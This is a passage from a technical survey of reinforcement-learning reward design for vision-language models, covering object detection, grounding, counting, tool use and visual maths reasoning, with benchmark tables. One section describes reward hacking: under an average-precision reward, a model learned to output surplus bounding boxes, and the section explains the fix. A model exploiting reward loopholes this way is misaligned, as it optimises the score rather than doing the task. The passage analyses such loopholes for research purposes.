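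Suppose the model draws three boxes, and the third matches nothing:

| Box | IoU | Confidence | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.47 | | 0.80 |

Adding 1 for correct format gives a reward of 0.47 + 0.80 + 1 = 2.27. Without the false third box it would be 0.70 + 0.80 + 1 = 2.50, so the rule discourages false boxes. But if the model also left out the second box, which marks a real object, the reward would rise to 2.70. This is because the means cover only the boxes the model drew, so the formula does not penalize missed objects.

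The confidence score also encourages overconfidence. If a box has a 60% chance of matching, reporting a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.52 on average, while reporting 1 scores 0.60. The best policy reports 1 whenever a match is more likely than not, and 0 otherwise.

For classification the rule is simpler, with 1 for the correct label, 0 for any other, and the format reward on top.

### Learning from a few images

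The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Detection scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its boxes are right. COCO is a standard set of everyday photographs with labelled boxes, and LVIS adds rarer categories. In LISA, the target objects are described indirectly, for example as something a bird could land on.

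| Task | Training images | Before | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars (accuracy) | 1 per category | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| Detection, 8 COCO categories (mAP) | 8 | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| Detection, 8 COCO categories (mAP) | 128 | 19.6 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Detection, 6 rare LVIS categories (mAP) | 1 to 10 per category | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
| Locating objects in LISA (mean IoU) | 239 | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |

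With one image per category, around 100 images in all, GRPO raised classification accuracy on cars from 56.8% to 93.8%, while SFT lowered it to 30.0%. One photograph of each car model can't teach a network to recognise it from every angle, so most of the knowledge was probably there before training and GRPO made the network better at using it. Sixteen images per category added little more, bringing the average over the four datasets only to 85.3%.

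Detection also improved for categories outside the training data. Liu and colleagues trained on 6,000 annotations from 65 COCO categories and tested on 15 others. GRPO raised the 2B model's mAP on these 15 categories from 9.8 to 31.3, while SFT raised it to only 13.6. The 7B model's mAP rose from 26.3 to 35.8 with GRPO.

They attribute GRPO's advantage over SFT to deeper understanding of the task and to the written reasoning, but the comparison doesn't isolate either cause. SFT trained the model to imitate the recorded answers, whereas GRPO let it write reasoning first, so the two runs differed in both what the model wrote and how it learned.

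### One object, one box

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an easier task with a harder one. In the easier task, the model draws a box around the one object a phrase describes. The reward is the IoU with the true box, plus 1 for correct format. *LOCUS* (2026) uses almost the same rule to train a model to find small details in large images, but takes a weighted average of the IoU and format scores.

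Shen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO and, separately, with SFT on RefCOCO and two related datasets, whose phrases describe an object's position or appearance. On RefCOCO, GRPO raised accuracy from 88.7% to 90.6%, while SFT left it unchanged. They then tested both models on LISA-Grounding, where finding the object can require outside knowledge, such as what a goalkeeper does. GRPO raised accuracy there from 56.5% to 63.16% (63.14% in the paper's results table), while SFT lowered it to 54.82%.

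This is good evidence that the skill transfers, because the training phrases needed no such knowledge. The IoU reward may have helped because it scores a box by how much it overlaps the correct one. SFT treats the coordinates as text to copy, so a box that is two pixels off counts as wrong tokens. Under the IoU reward, that box scores nearly as well as a perfect one, and a box on the wrong person scores close to zero.

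### How average precision let surplus boxes through

In the harder task, the model receives a list of descriptions and must draw a labelled box around every match. Shen and colleagues first used average precision as the reward because the tests would use it too, but the model learned to draw far too many boxes.

To compute average precision (AP) for a category, a program goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident. A box is correct if it sufficiently overlaps a true box that hasn't already been matched to an earlier prediction. After each box, the program records the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and the recall, which is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the average of AP over categories.

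Suppose an image has two cars and a list of five boxes, of which the first two are correct and the other three are duplicates. Precision is 1 at both recall 0.5 and recall 1. The duplicates then lower precision to 0.4, but recall can't rise any further, so the average precision (AP) is still 1.

Shen and colleagues found a second gap. Their prompts listed every category in the image along with one to three that were absent, and COCO's official scoring code skips any category that has no true box in the image. Predicting a bicycle in an image without one therefore did not lower the reward. A policy that was unsure about an object could only gain by including it. Longer lists tended to score at least as well as the others in their group, so GRPO reinforced them. Answers grew much longer during training, especially without the KL penalty. A later section covers this kind of reward hacking more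 broadly.

The fix, called odLength, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the number of boxes:

$$R = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{true boxes}}{\text{predicted boxes}}\right)\times \mathrm{mAP}.$$

If the model draws five boxes for two cars, its reward is now multiplied by 0.4. If it draws only one box, the factor stays at 1, but the missed car still lowers the AP.

The table compares the rewards on COCO, excluding categories with more than ten boxes, and on OVDEval, a detection test with harder descriptions. The COCO test asks about all 80 categories, so extra boxes count as errors.

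| Training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 25.5 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 53.2 | 26.5 |
| GRPO, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 21.5 |
| GRPO, mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
| GRPO, mAP with odLength | 21.1 | 67.3 | 31.0 |

Training with either unmodified AP reward made the model worse. With odLength, it scored 21.1 on COCO and beat SFT, whose score is 17.8 in the paper's introduction but 18.5 in its results table.

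After the change, Shen and colleagues saw the model use its written reasoning to work out which of the listed objects were present before it drew any boxes. They call this the "OD aha moment", where OD stands for object detection. The new reward encourages this behavior because boxes for absent objects now lower the reward. But the evidence consists of example answers, and the prompt already told the model to write out its thinking. They didn't test whether the reasoning caused the improvement.

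GRPO's lead over SFT comes partly from SFT making the model worse. On OVDEval's descriptions of position, GRPO scored 42.9 and SFT 33.7, but the model had scored 47.9 before either kind of training. The factor may also make a model's predictions more conservative. In the 32-billion-parameter version, precision rose from 57.3 to 74.0, while recall rose only from 47.6 to 48.7.

### Penalising misses and raising the standard

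Average precision (AP) can leave surplus boxes unpenalized, and a mean over the predicted boxes can do the same for missed objects. In *Perception-R1*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to penalize both errors. They trained the 3B Qwen2.5-VL on 10,000 COCO images and added parts to the reward one at a time. The model's AP before training was 16.1.

| Reward, in addition to format | COCO AP |
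|---|---|
| IoU | 18.8 |
| IoU and class label | 20.2 |
| IoU, class label and F1 | 27.6 |
| IoU, class label, F1 and a penalty for missed objects | 28.1 |

F1 falls when the model draws too many boxes or too few. It contributed more than all the other parts together.

The program also has to match predicted boxes with true ones. If the model lists the right-hand car first and the annotations list the left-hand car first, comparing them in order gives two perfect boxes an overlap of zero each. Yu and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total reward. When they compared boxes in order instead, their full system's AP fell from 31.9 to 23.5.

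An AP of 31.9 is still modest for a detector. DETR, a specialised 2020 model with 41 million parameters, scores 42.0 on the same test. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, 2026) notes that language models writing coordinates as tokens have rarely matched detectors that predict them as numbers.

A fixed rule can also stop being useful once the policy satisfies it. *Vision-R1*, by Zhan and colleagues (not the mathematical reasoning project of the same name), rewards precision and recall and tightens the rule partway through training. Their Griffon-G-7B model was already good at locating objects and soon earned high precision rewards. It then gained mainly by finding more objects, without drawing better boxes. In the second phase, high-quality boxes receive the full reward of 1, which encourages the model to refine its boxes.

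Tightening the rule halfway through training helped Griffon-G but reduced the gain for a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its COCO mAP rose from 17.7 to 23.3 with the change and to 26.6 without it. Zhan and colleagues explain that the model couldn't meet the stricter standard, which made training less efficient.

Their training set had 49,000 examples. On ODINW-13, a group of 13 specialised detection datasets covering subjects such as mushrooms and potholes, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 37.0 to 46.0, while SFT lowered it to 35.0. The training set included examples from ODINW-13, so the gain doesn't show transfer to new kinds of images. However, GRPO did less harm to other abilities than SFT. Accuracy on GQA rose from 58.8% to 61.0% after GRPO but fell to 53.5% after SFT, and accuracy on questions about charts fell by 1.5 points after GRPO and 4.1 after SFT.

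Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found that a moderate standard worked best in *Visual-RFT++*, an extension of Visual-RFT. They varied the IoU that a box needs to count as a match, using eight training images for each of eight COCO categories. The 2B model's mAP was 45.1 with a threshold of 0.3, 47.4 with 0.5 and 43.6 with 0.7.

### Counting by pointing

Rewarding a model for giving the right number of cars can reinforce a lucky guess. Yu and colleagues made guessing harder by having the model mark each object with a point and then count the points. Their program matches these points to the true ones and bases the reward on the distances between them. A policy that guesses "three" without using the image must also guess three positions, which will rarely be right.

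On PixMo-Count, a set of counting questions about photographs, GRPO improved the 2B Qwen2-VL from 60.2% to 78.1%, while SFT gave 58.0%. This was GRPO's largest advantage over SFT among the tasks tested. On RefCOCO, where one box is enough, GRPO scored 89.1% and SFT 88.2%.

Finer scoring doesn't always help. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) compared a reward that scores only detection with one that also favours accurate outlines. On crowded scenes, F1 rose from 71.9 to 80.9 with the simple reward and to 80.2 with the finer one. The two rewards also produced equally accurate outlines. The paper's explanation is that the model points to an object before outlining it, so learning to point well improves the outline.

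A model can exploit partial credit for location. In *PointRL* (2026), a point can score well by being close to an extra cue near the target even if it misses the target, so the method caps the reward for such answers. Rewarding distance alone raised accuracy from 56.1% to 60.2%, and the full reward, which includes the cap and credit for covering the target, raised it to 65.6%. These figures come from single runs, and the experiment didn't isolate the cap's share of the gain. *GeoVista* (2026), which trains a model on very large satellite and aerial images, rewards both object counts and box overlap but gives no reward if the program can't parse the answer.

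### Rewards for using tools

Visual-RFT++ also applies GRPO to two tasks in which the model uses tools. In the first, the image is rotated, dark, blurred or noisy, or needs cropping, and the model can write Python code to repair it before answering. The prompt doesn't name the distortion, so the model has to recognise it from the image. In the second, the model has to search the web to answer a question about an image. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,200 examples for the first task and only 20 for the second.

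Each turn gets its own reward. A final answer is scored by its word overlap with the correct answer, and a search query by its similarity in meaning to a query that an annotator wrote. Any code block scores 1, whatever the code does. The format reward is added to this reward.

With this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's word-overlap score (F1) rose from 32.1 to 50.7 on the coding task and from 53.5 to 63.8 on the search task. Access to the tools explains only part of the gain, since the untrained model scored 37.8 when it could run Python and 55.7 when it could search. GPT-4o scored higher than the trained model with the same tools, reaching 59.0 on coding and 72.1 on search.

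Liu and colleagues also tried other rewards for the code:

| Reward for code | Score on the coding task |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 |
| None | 35.6 |
| 1 for any code block | 50.7 |
| 1 if the code runs | 51.3 |
| Similarity to a reference program | 28.4 |

Requiring the code to run made almost no difference, because 98.5% of the programs ran anyway. Rewarding similarity to a reference program left the model worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that this reward penalises valid solutions that look different from the reference.

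The successful reward trains the model to write code, but not to choose the right code. GRPO treats each turn as a separate sample, and the reward for the final answer doesn't carry back to the code before it. A program that turns the image the right way up and one that turns it the wrong way both earn a reward of 1. The 7B model still chose the right kind of operation 86% of the time, presumably because it could already recognise most distortions. For images rotated by 180 degrees, it did so 68% of the time.

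This rule may also encourage unnecessary tool use, since a code block always earns a reward of 1 and an immediate answer earns at most 1. Across both tasks, using tools required 2.8 times as many tokens and took about 1.5 times as long as answering directly. *AdaptVision* (2025) uses a separate reward term to discourage overreliance on tool calls.

### Does written reasoning help?

Most of these projects copied the format of text-only reasoning models, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers. It isn't obvious that drawing a box requires this. Yu and colleagues trained and tested models with and without the written reasoning, and the results without it were better on all four tasks:

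| Task | Before training | GRPO with reasoning | GRPO without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating one object (RefCOCO) | 86.8 | 75.1 | 89.1 |
| Reading a page of text | 94.4 | 77.3 | 95.7 |
| Counting (PixMo-Count) | 60.2 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| Detection (COCO) | 16.1 | 25.7 | 28.1 |

Training with reasoning made the model worse than before on the first two tasks, but it still gave most of the gain on counting and detection. Yu and colleagues argue that current perception tasks depend on visual patterns that language doesn't help with, and they cite similar findings for image classification. This casts some doubt on the role Visual-RFT assigns to reasoning in its classification results.

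The GRPO reward is another possible explanation. Rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces any faulty description that came before it, and such descriptions can mislead the model when it writes the next answer. The models were also small, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and larger ones might write reasoning that does less harm.

VLM-R1's results don't fully agree. Its 3B model wrote out its reasoning and still improved on RefCOCO by 1.9 points, so reasoning doesn't always prevent improvement on the simple task. The model gained more on LISA-Grounding, where it has to work out which object the words refer to before locating that object. Written reasoning could plausibly help with that step. But Shen and colleagues didn't train a version without reasoning, so the gain on LISA-Grounding may have come from the IoU reward alone.

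## Rewarding correct answers in visual reasoning

Drawing a box may not need written reasoning, but solving a geometry problem usually does. The model has to read lengths and labels from the diagram, pick a theorem and calculate, and a mistake in any of these steps can make the answer wrong. Most GRPO projects on image-based maths, science and chart questions reward a correct final answer and add some reward for format. As Zhou and colleagues point out, such a reward doesn't identify which steps helped. A model that misreads a diagram gets the same zero for its answer as one that reads it correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake.

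### Combining the answer and format rewards

*LMM-R1* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a weighted format reward to the answer reward. In the mathematical project *Vision-R1* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the detection method of the same name, the final rule gives 1 only if both the answer and the format are right. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained the VLAA-Thinker family of models with a similar rule, which gives 0 whenever the program can't extract a valid answer.

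A more recent recipe, LoRe, comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Reason*. Its reward is

$$R = \min\{1,\; r_{\mathrm{acc}} + (1 - r_{\mathrm{acc}})(0.03\, r_{\mathrm{fmt}} + r_{\mathrm{loc}})\},$$

where $r_{\mathrm{acc}}$ scores the answer, $r_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ the format, and $r_{\mathrm{loc}}$ a box around the part of the image that matters. A correct answer earns 1 whatever else the model does. The other two terms only separate wrong answers from each other.

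| Answer | Format | Equal rewards added | Both required | LoRe without the box term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If correct formatting and a correct answer earn equal rewards, a well-formatted wrong answer scores the same as a badly formatted correct one. If the reward requires both, these two answers both score 0. Only LoRe's rule ranks the correct answer higher, though in practice a program often can't extract a badly formatted answer at all.

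Checking an answer takes more than matching text. Zhang and colleagues' program converts the model's answer and the correct one into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. For VLAA-Thinker, Chen and colleagues wrote separate rules for digits, multiple-choice letters, formulas and boxes, and used a learned reward model for open-ended questions. On three maths tests, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 25.3 before training, 29.1 after training with all the rules, and 31.5 when the reward model was added. Without the box rule, it averaged 29.4, so rewarding the model for locating objects did not measurably improve its mathematics. Without the multiple-choice rule, it averaged 24.6, slightly below its score before training.

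### Choosing the questions

Like DAPO, LoRe discards groups of answers that all earn the same reward, which removes questions that the model currently always or never solves. But the filter compares total rewards, so a small format bonus can keep an unsolved question in the batch. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and one of them also breaks the format. Seven answers earn the bonus of 0.03 and one earns 0. The standard GRPO formula gives the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the other −2.65, the same as for seven correct answers and one wrong one. Format therefore determines the whole update for this group, even though the bonus is small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

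Other projects select questions before training. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, solve the VLAA-Thinker questions from written descriptions of the images. If the model reconsidered a step in its solution, they treated the question as hard and kept it for GRPO. They put the easier questions in the SFT set. Zhang and colleagues started from 360,000 image questions, kept the roughly 130,000 whose answer was a number or an option letter, and used half of those. Answers in these formats can be scored reliably, but many of the remaining questions need little reasoning.

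### Starting with worked reasoning

*Vision-R1* first tried GRPO alone on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 10,000 maths questions. Average accuracy on the MathVista, MathVerse and MM-Math tests rose only from 49.6% to 50.7%, and accuracy on MM-Math fell from 34.1% to 28.8%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the model needed to learn longer reasoning before GRPO could improve it.

The SFT data contained 200,000 worked examples. For each image, a VLM wrote a description and a rough solution, then used both to write a fuller description. DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem from the fuller description, and only solutions that reached the correct answer were kept. SFT then trained Qwen2.5-VL to produce the same reasoning from the image.

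SFT on these examples lowered accuracy. The model now wrote very long solutions, though its correct ones tended to be short. GRPO with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues then tried a two-stage schedule. The first stage sampled 16 answers per question, each up to 4,000 tokens long, and the second sampled 8 answers of up to 8,000 tokens. Halving the number of answers keeps the compute for the two stages about equal.

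| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | |
| GRPO only | 50.7% | 1,285 |
| GRPO with the length schedule, no SFT | 51.8% | |
| SFT only | 44.5% | 3,566 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a 16,000-token limit | 47.7% | 3,107 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a 4,000-token limit | 54.3% | |
| SFT, then GRPO with the length schedule | 55.4% | 2,057 |
| SFT on answers without reasoning, then scheduled GRPO | 39.8% | |

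Most of the benefit comes from the tight limit at the start, since keeping the limit at 4,000 tokens throughout gives 54.3%. This may be because rambling solutions run out of space before reaching an answer and get no reward, so GRPO reinforces the shorter correct ones. The number of answers per question doesn't explain the gain, because 16 answers with the long limit still gave only 47.9%.

VLAA-Thinker seems to show the opposite. Chen and colleagues prepared their SFT data similarly, with captions from GPT-4o and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, but they conclude that SFT is incompatible with GRPO in multimodal reasoning. The instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 32.5 on six tests with GRPO alone but 19.8 with SFT followed by GRPO, well below the 28.8 it scored before either. The base version, which hadn't been tuned to follow instructions, lost less, scoring 30.7 with GRPO alone and 25.7 with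 SFT first. More SFT data lowered scores further. With SFT alone, the 3B Qwen2.5-VL fell from 31.8 to 21.6 after 25,000 examples and to 12.7 after 126,000.

The two projects' results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, SFT lowered accuracy, and GRPO without a tight length limit failed to recover the loss. *Vision-R1* recovered it with a training schedule that scored 4.7 points higher than GRPO alone. The same schedule would be worth testing on the VLAA-Thinker models, where SFT lowered accuracy more.

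Rewards early in GRPO training can be misleading. In VLAA-Thinker's runs, a model that began with SFT on 10,000 examples started GRPO with a reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the model without SFT. By the end, the SFT model had reached about 0.35 and the other model about 0.5. The SFT model also wrote the longest answers, so longer reasoning didn't predict a better result either.

### Starting with text

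Zhang and colleagues trained the 3B Qwen2.5-VL on 40,000 text-only maths problems before giving it image questions. Text problems are plentiful and harder than most image questions with checkable answers. They used PPO instead of GRPO.

The two right-hand columns below come from MathVerse, which presents problems in several versions, ranging from those with most of the information in the text to those with all of it in the image.

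| Reinforcement learning on | Text-only tests | Image tests | MathVerse, mostly text | MathVerse, image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9 | 36.1 | 43.2 | 28.4 |
| Mixed image questions | 44.5 | 38.7 | | |
| Text | 51.1 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 25.0 |
| Text, then mixed image questions | 51.4 | 41.0 | | |
| Geometry images | | | 47.6 | 27.0 |
| Text, then geometry images | 49.1 | 39.3 | 51.0 | 36.7 |

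Text-only training raised the average score on image tests slightly more than training on images did. It made the model better at problems stated in words, but worse at the same kind of problem when the model had to read everything from the picture (the image-only column).

Training only on geometry images had the same effect. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on the wordy version and fell by 1.4 on the image-only one, even though every training question came with a diagram. The answer reward seems to have improved the model's reasoning but not its reading of diagrams. Only the two stages together raised the image-only score, by 8.3 points over the untrained model. Perhaps once the model could do the mathematics, misread diagrams caused more of its remaining errors, so training began to reward reading them correctly. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and the two-stage model also had more training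 in total, which could explain the gain.

Training on mixed image questions also shortened the model's answers, from about 150 tokens to under 80, as it learned to name what it saw and answer. Training on text lengthened answers from 600 tokens to about 800. When text training came first, in a two-stage process, answers to image questions settled at 200 to 250 tokens. On MMStar, a general visual test, the short-answer model scored slightly higher than the two-stage model (58.8 against 58.0), so the longer reasoning mainly helped with mathematics.

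The first, text-only stage can also use SFT. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model this way on worked solutions to the same 40,000 problems, it got much worse. Reinforcement learning on geometry then raised it above its original level, but it still did worse than the model trained with reinforcement learning in both stages. Results for 7-billion-parameter models are more favourable to text-only SFT. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* that SFT on text-only reasoning prepares a VLM for reinforcement learning better than SFT on reasoning about images.

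They looked for the cause in the model's attention. Their visual attention score is the attention that the user's tokens give to the image, divided by the attention those tokens give to the system prompt (the fixed instructions before the conversation). Across ten models, the score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on image-based maths. Models that had started with text-only reasoning gave 15% to 20% more attention to the image than those trained on multimodal reasoning.

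A ratio like this can mislead. If the image receives 30% of the attention and the system prompt 3%, the score is 10, and halving the system prompt's share doubles the score without any extra attention to the image. The ten models also differ in more than their first training stage. Luo and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening directly. When they amplified the image tokens and weakened the system tokens while the model was answering, accuracy rose by one or two points in the three models they tried. Attention therefore seems to matter, but by itself it explains little of the difference between strong and weak models. More attention also doesn't guarantee more accurate reading, as the drop on image-only problems after text training suggests.

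### Preference pairs before group rewards

Developers don't have to choose between DPO and GRPO. InternVL, a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which extends DPO with two further terms. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = w_p\,\underbrace{\big[-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)\big]}_{\text{preference}} + w_q\,\underbrace{\big[-\log\sigma(r_w - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - r_l)\big]}_{\text{quality}} + w_g\,\underbrace{\Big[-\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,q)\Big]}_{\text{generation}}.$$

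The preference term is the ordinary DPO loss. The quality term scores each answer separately against $\delta$, a running average of past rewards. The first half of this term has the same form as mDPO's anchor. The generation term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer.

Both extra terms counter DPO's tendency to make the chosen answer less likely. In the two cases used earlier for mDPO, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers are +2 and −3 in the first case and −2 and −7 in the second. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the preference term is 0.47 in both cases, but the quality term is 1.15 in the first and 1.20 in the second. For a chosen answer of 100 tokens, the generation term is also 0.04 higher in the second case. These differences are small, but both make the loss lower in the first case, where the chosen answer has become more likely.

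For questions with a known answer, the model writes several solutions, and a correct one is paired with an incorrect one. The check that provides GRPO's reward therefore also determines which solution is preferred. For open questions, the model is given the first half of an answer and finishes it without seeing the image, and the result becomes the rejected answer. These pairs favour text written with the image, but the policy can still learn to tell the two answers apart by their wording.

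InternVL3.5 (2025) runs MPO first and then an online method, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team developed. GSPO keeps GRPO's advantages but replaces the token-by-token probability ratio with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid I,q)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

If one token in a 100-token answer becomes 1.5 times as likely and the others don't change, GRPO may clip that token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, which in this case is only 1.004. It therefore clips either the whole answer or none of it, which suits a reward that also scores the whole answer.

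The offline stage takes less compute, and running it first can make the online stage more efficient. Suppose the model solves a type of problem 5% of the time. With eight answers per question, only 34% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. If MPO raises the success rate to 20%, that share rises to 83%, and far less of the compute used for sampling is wasted.

### When longer reasoning hurts

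All of these methods encourage the model to write more, or at least better, before it answers. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the extra text. They interrupted the reasoning of three models, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and R1-OneVision, at commas, full stops and line breaks. They then told the model that time was up and asked for an answer.

Accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning. In one example, Vision-R1 answered six when asked directly how many cats were in a photograph of four white cats. When interrupted after describing two of the cats, it correctly answered four. When allowed to finish, it described a fifth cat hidden under the others and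 answered five.

GPT-5 sorted Vision-R1's wrong answers by cause. Tian and colleagues counted an error as recoverable if Vision-R1 gave the correct answer at any earlier stopping point.

| Cause | Share of errors | Recoverable, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.2% | 32.4% |
| Logic | 33.1% | 8.4% |
| Knowledge | 11.7% | 3.8% |

By this measure, the model had answered correctly at some point in 59% of the cases that ended in a perception error, but in only 25% of those that ended in a logical error. The measure is lenient because each stopping point gives the model another chance to guess correctly. But lucky guesses should raise the figure for logical errors too, so they probably don't explain the whole difference.

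Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to "visual forgetting". In an example from MathVerse, the share of attention on the image fell from nearly 0.3 to almost nothing over 250 tokens. Some decline is inevitable because every new token takes a share of the attention, so they tested whether reinserting the image helped. Doing so at four points in the reasoning raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" helped less.

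Their training remedy, vision-anchored policy optimisation (VAPO), checks during GRPO whether the model can still read the image. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each training image, without seeing the question. The program cuts the model's reasoning at 20 random points, adds a claim at each and asks whether it is correct. If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 otherwise, and $a_k/T$ is how far through the reasoning the check falls, then

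$$R_{\mathrm{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}, \qquad R = R_{\mathrm{acc}} + R_{\mathrm{fmt}} + 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\mathrm{acc}}=1]\,R_{\mathrm{perc}}.$$

Later checks count for more because perception tends to fail late in the reasoning. With four checks at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning, missing only the first gives $R_{\mathrm{perc}} = 0.87$, while missing only the last gives 0.60. Wrong answers get no perception reward, so the model can't get it just by writing almost nothing and judging the claims well.

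The effect is larger than the weight of 0.1 suggests. When every answer in a group is correct and well formatted, ordinary GRPO gets no learning signal from that group. VAPO still ranks the answers by how well the model could read the image while reasoning, and normalisation turns the small differences in reward into full-sized advantages.

VAPO's 7B model averaged 51.1% on six maths tests, compared with 49.1% for Vision-R1, and 63.1% on four general tests, compared with 59.9%. On HallusionBench it scored 57.4% and Vision-R1 49.5%. The two models had different training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the reward. A controlled test varied only the number of checks, and accuracy rose from plain GRPO's level until it flattened at about 20. VAPO's accuracy also kept rising to the end of the reasoning, which suggests that long reasoning doesn't have to damage perception. (Other rewards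 for perception come up in a later section.)

### Perception errors in the leading models

The models in Tian and colleagues' tests are small and date from 2025. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models, including the strongest available, on questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees several mugs and must say how many have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and 58% of the questions include an image. The strictest score requires the model to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

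| Model | Correct on one attempt | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, maths and algorithms | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one attributed 72% of wrong answers to visual perception. The share is partly due to the choice of questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. On the original pool of questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on maths and algorithms,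 at 76%. The models showed the opposite pattern on the final questions, scoring 83% on vision and 98% on maths and algorithms.

Extra reasoning helped only slightly with vision when Kelly and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Carbon. Lowering the model's reasoning effort from high to low cut its strict score from 97.5% to 55.1% for maths and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision. Tian and colleagues found that additional reasoning hurt, but they interrupted their model, which had to stop wherever it was. A model set to low effort can plan a short answer.

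More computation may help perception if it goes into the image instead of the text. Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LoopVL*, built a small VLM that passes its visual and text tokens through the same layers several times before it writes anything. It scored 74.5% on questions about charts and 38.5% on MathVision, compared with 51.1% and 30.6% for a model that has the same number of layers but uses each once. Training it took 2.7 times as much computation. A version that stopped updating the visual tokens after the first half of the passes was less accurate on all four tests, so part of the benefit comes from reworking the image's representation.

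Kelly and colleagues' results also suggest why rewarding answers may not remove these errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's mistakes cluster on particular questions. It succeeds on 95.6% of attempts, so if its mistakes were random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 49% of the time, but it does so 80.5% of the time. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. In GRPO, when every answer in a group is wrong, they all get a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from the answer reward.

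## What models learn when trained without the images

In the *LMM-R1* experiments, reinforcement learning on geometry diagrams improved the model on problems stated mostly in words and made it slightly worse on problems shown only in the picture. Blind training tests more directly what the images contribute. Researchers run GRPO as usual but remove each training image or replace it with a blank one, then test the model with real images. If the blind run improves as much as a normal one, training with the images added nothing that the test can detect. The no-image test of DPO, described earlier, follows the same logic. On common maths benchmarks, blind GRPO keeps half or more of the usual gain.

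### Half the gain without the pictures

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the 3B Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Each run took 100 steps on 1,288 problems, with the vision encoder frozen and only correct answers rewarded. Depending on the run, the questions came with the diagram, a written caption of it, a plain grey canvas, or nothing. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the 601 test problems with the diagrams and 6.8% without them. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over three runs of each kind.

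| Shown during training | Gain, tested with diagrams | Gain, tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | +23.8 | +3.6 |
| Caption | +17.1 | +3.7 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | +4.4 |
| Grey canvas | +12.5 | +3.2 |

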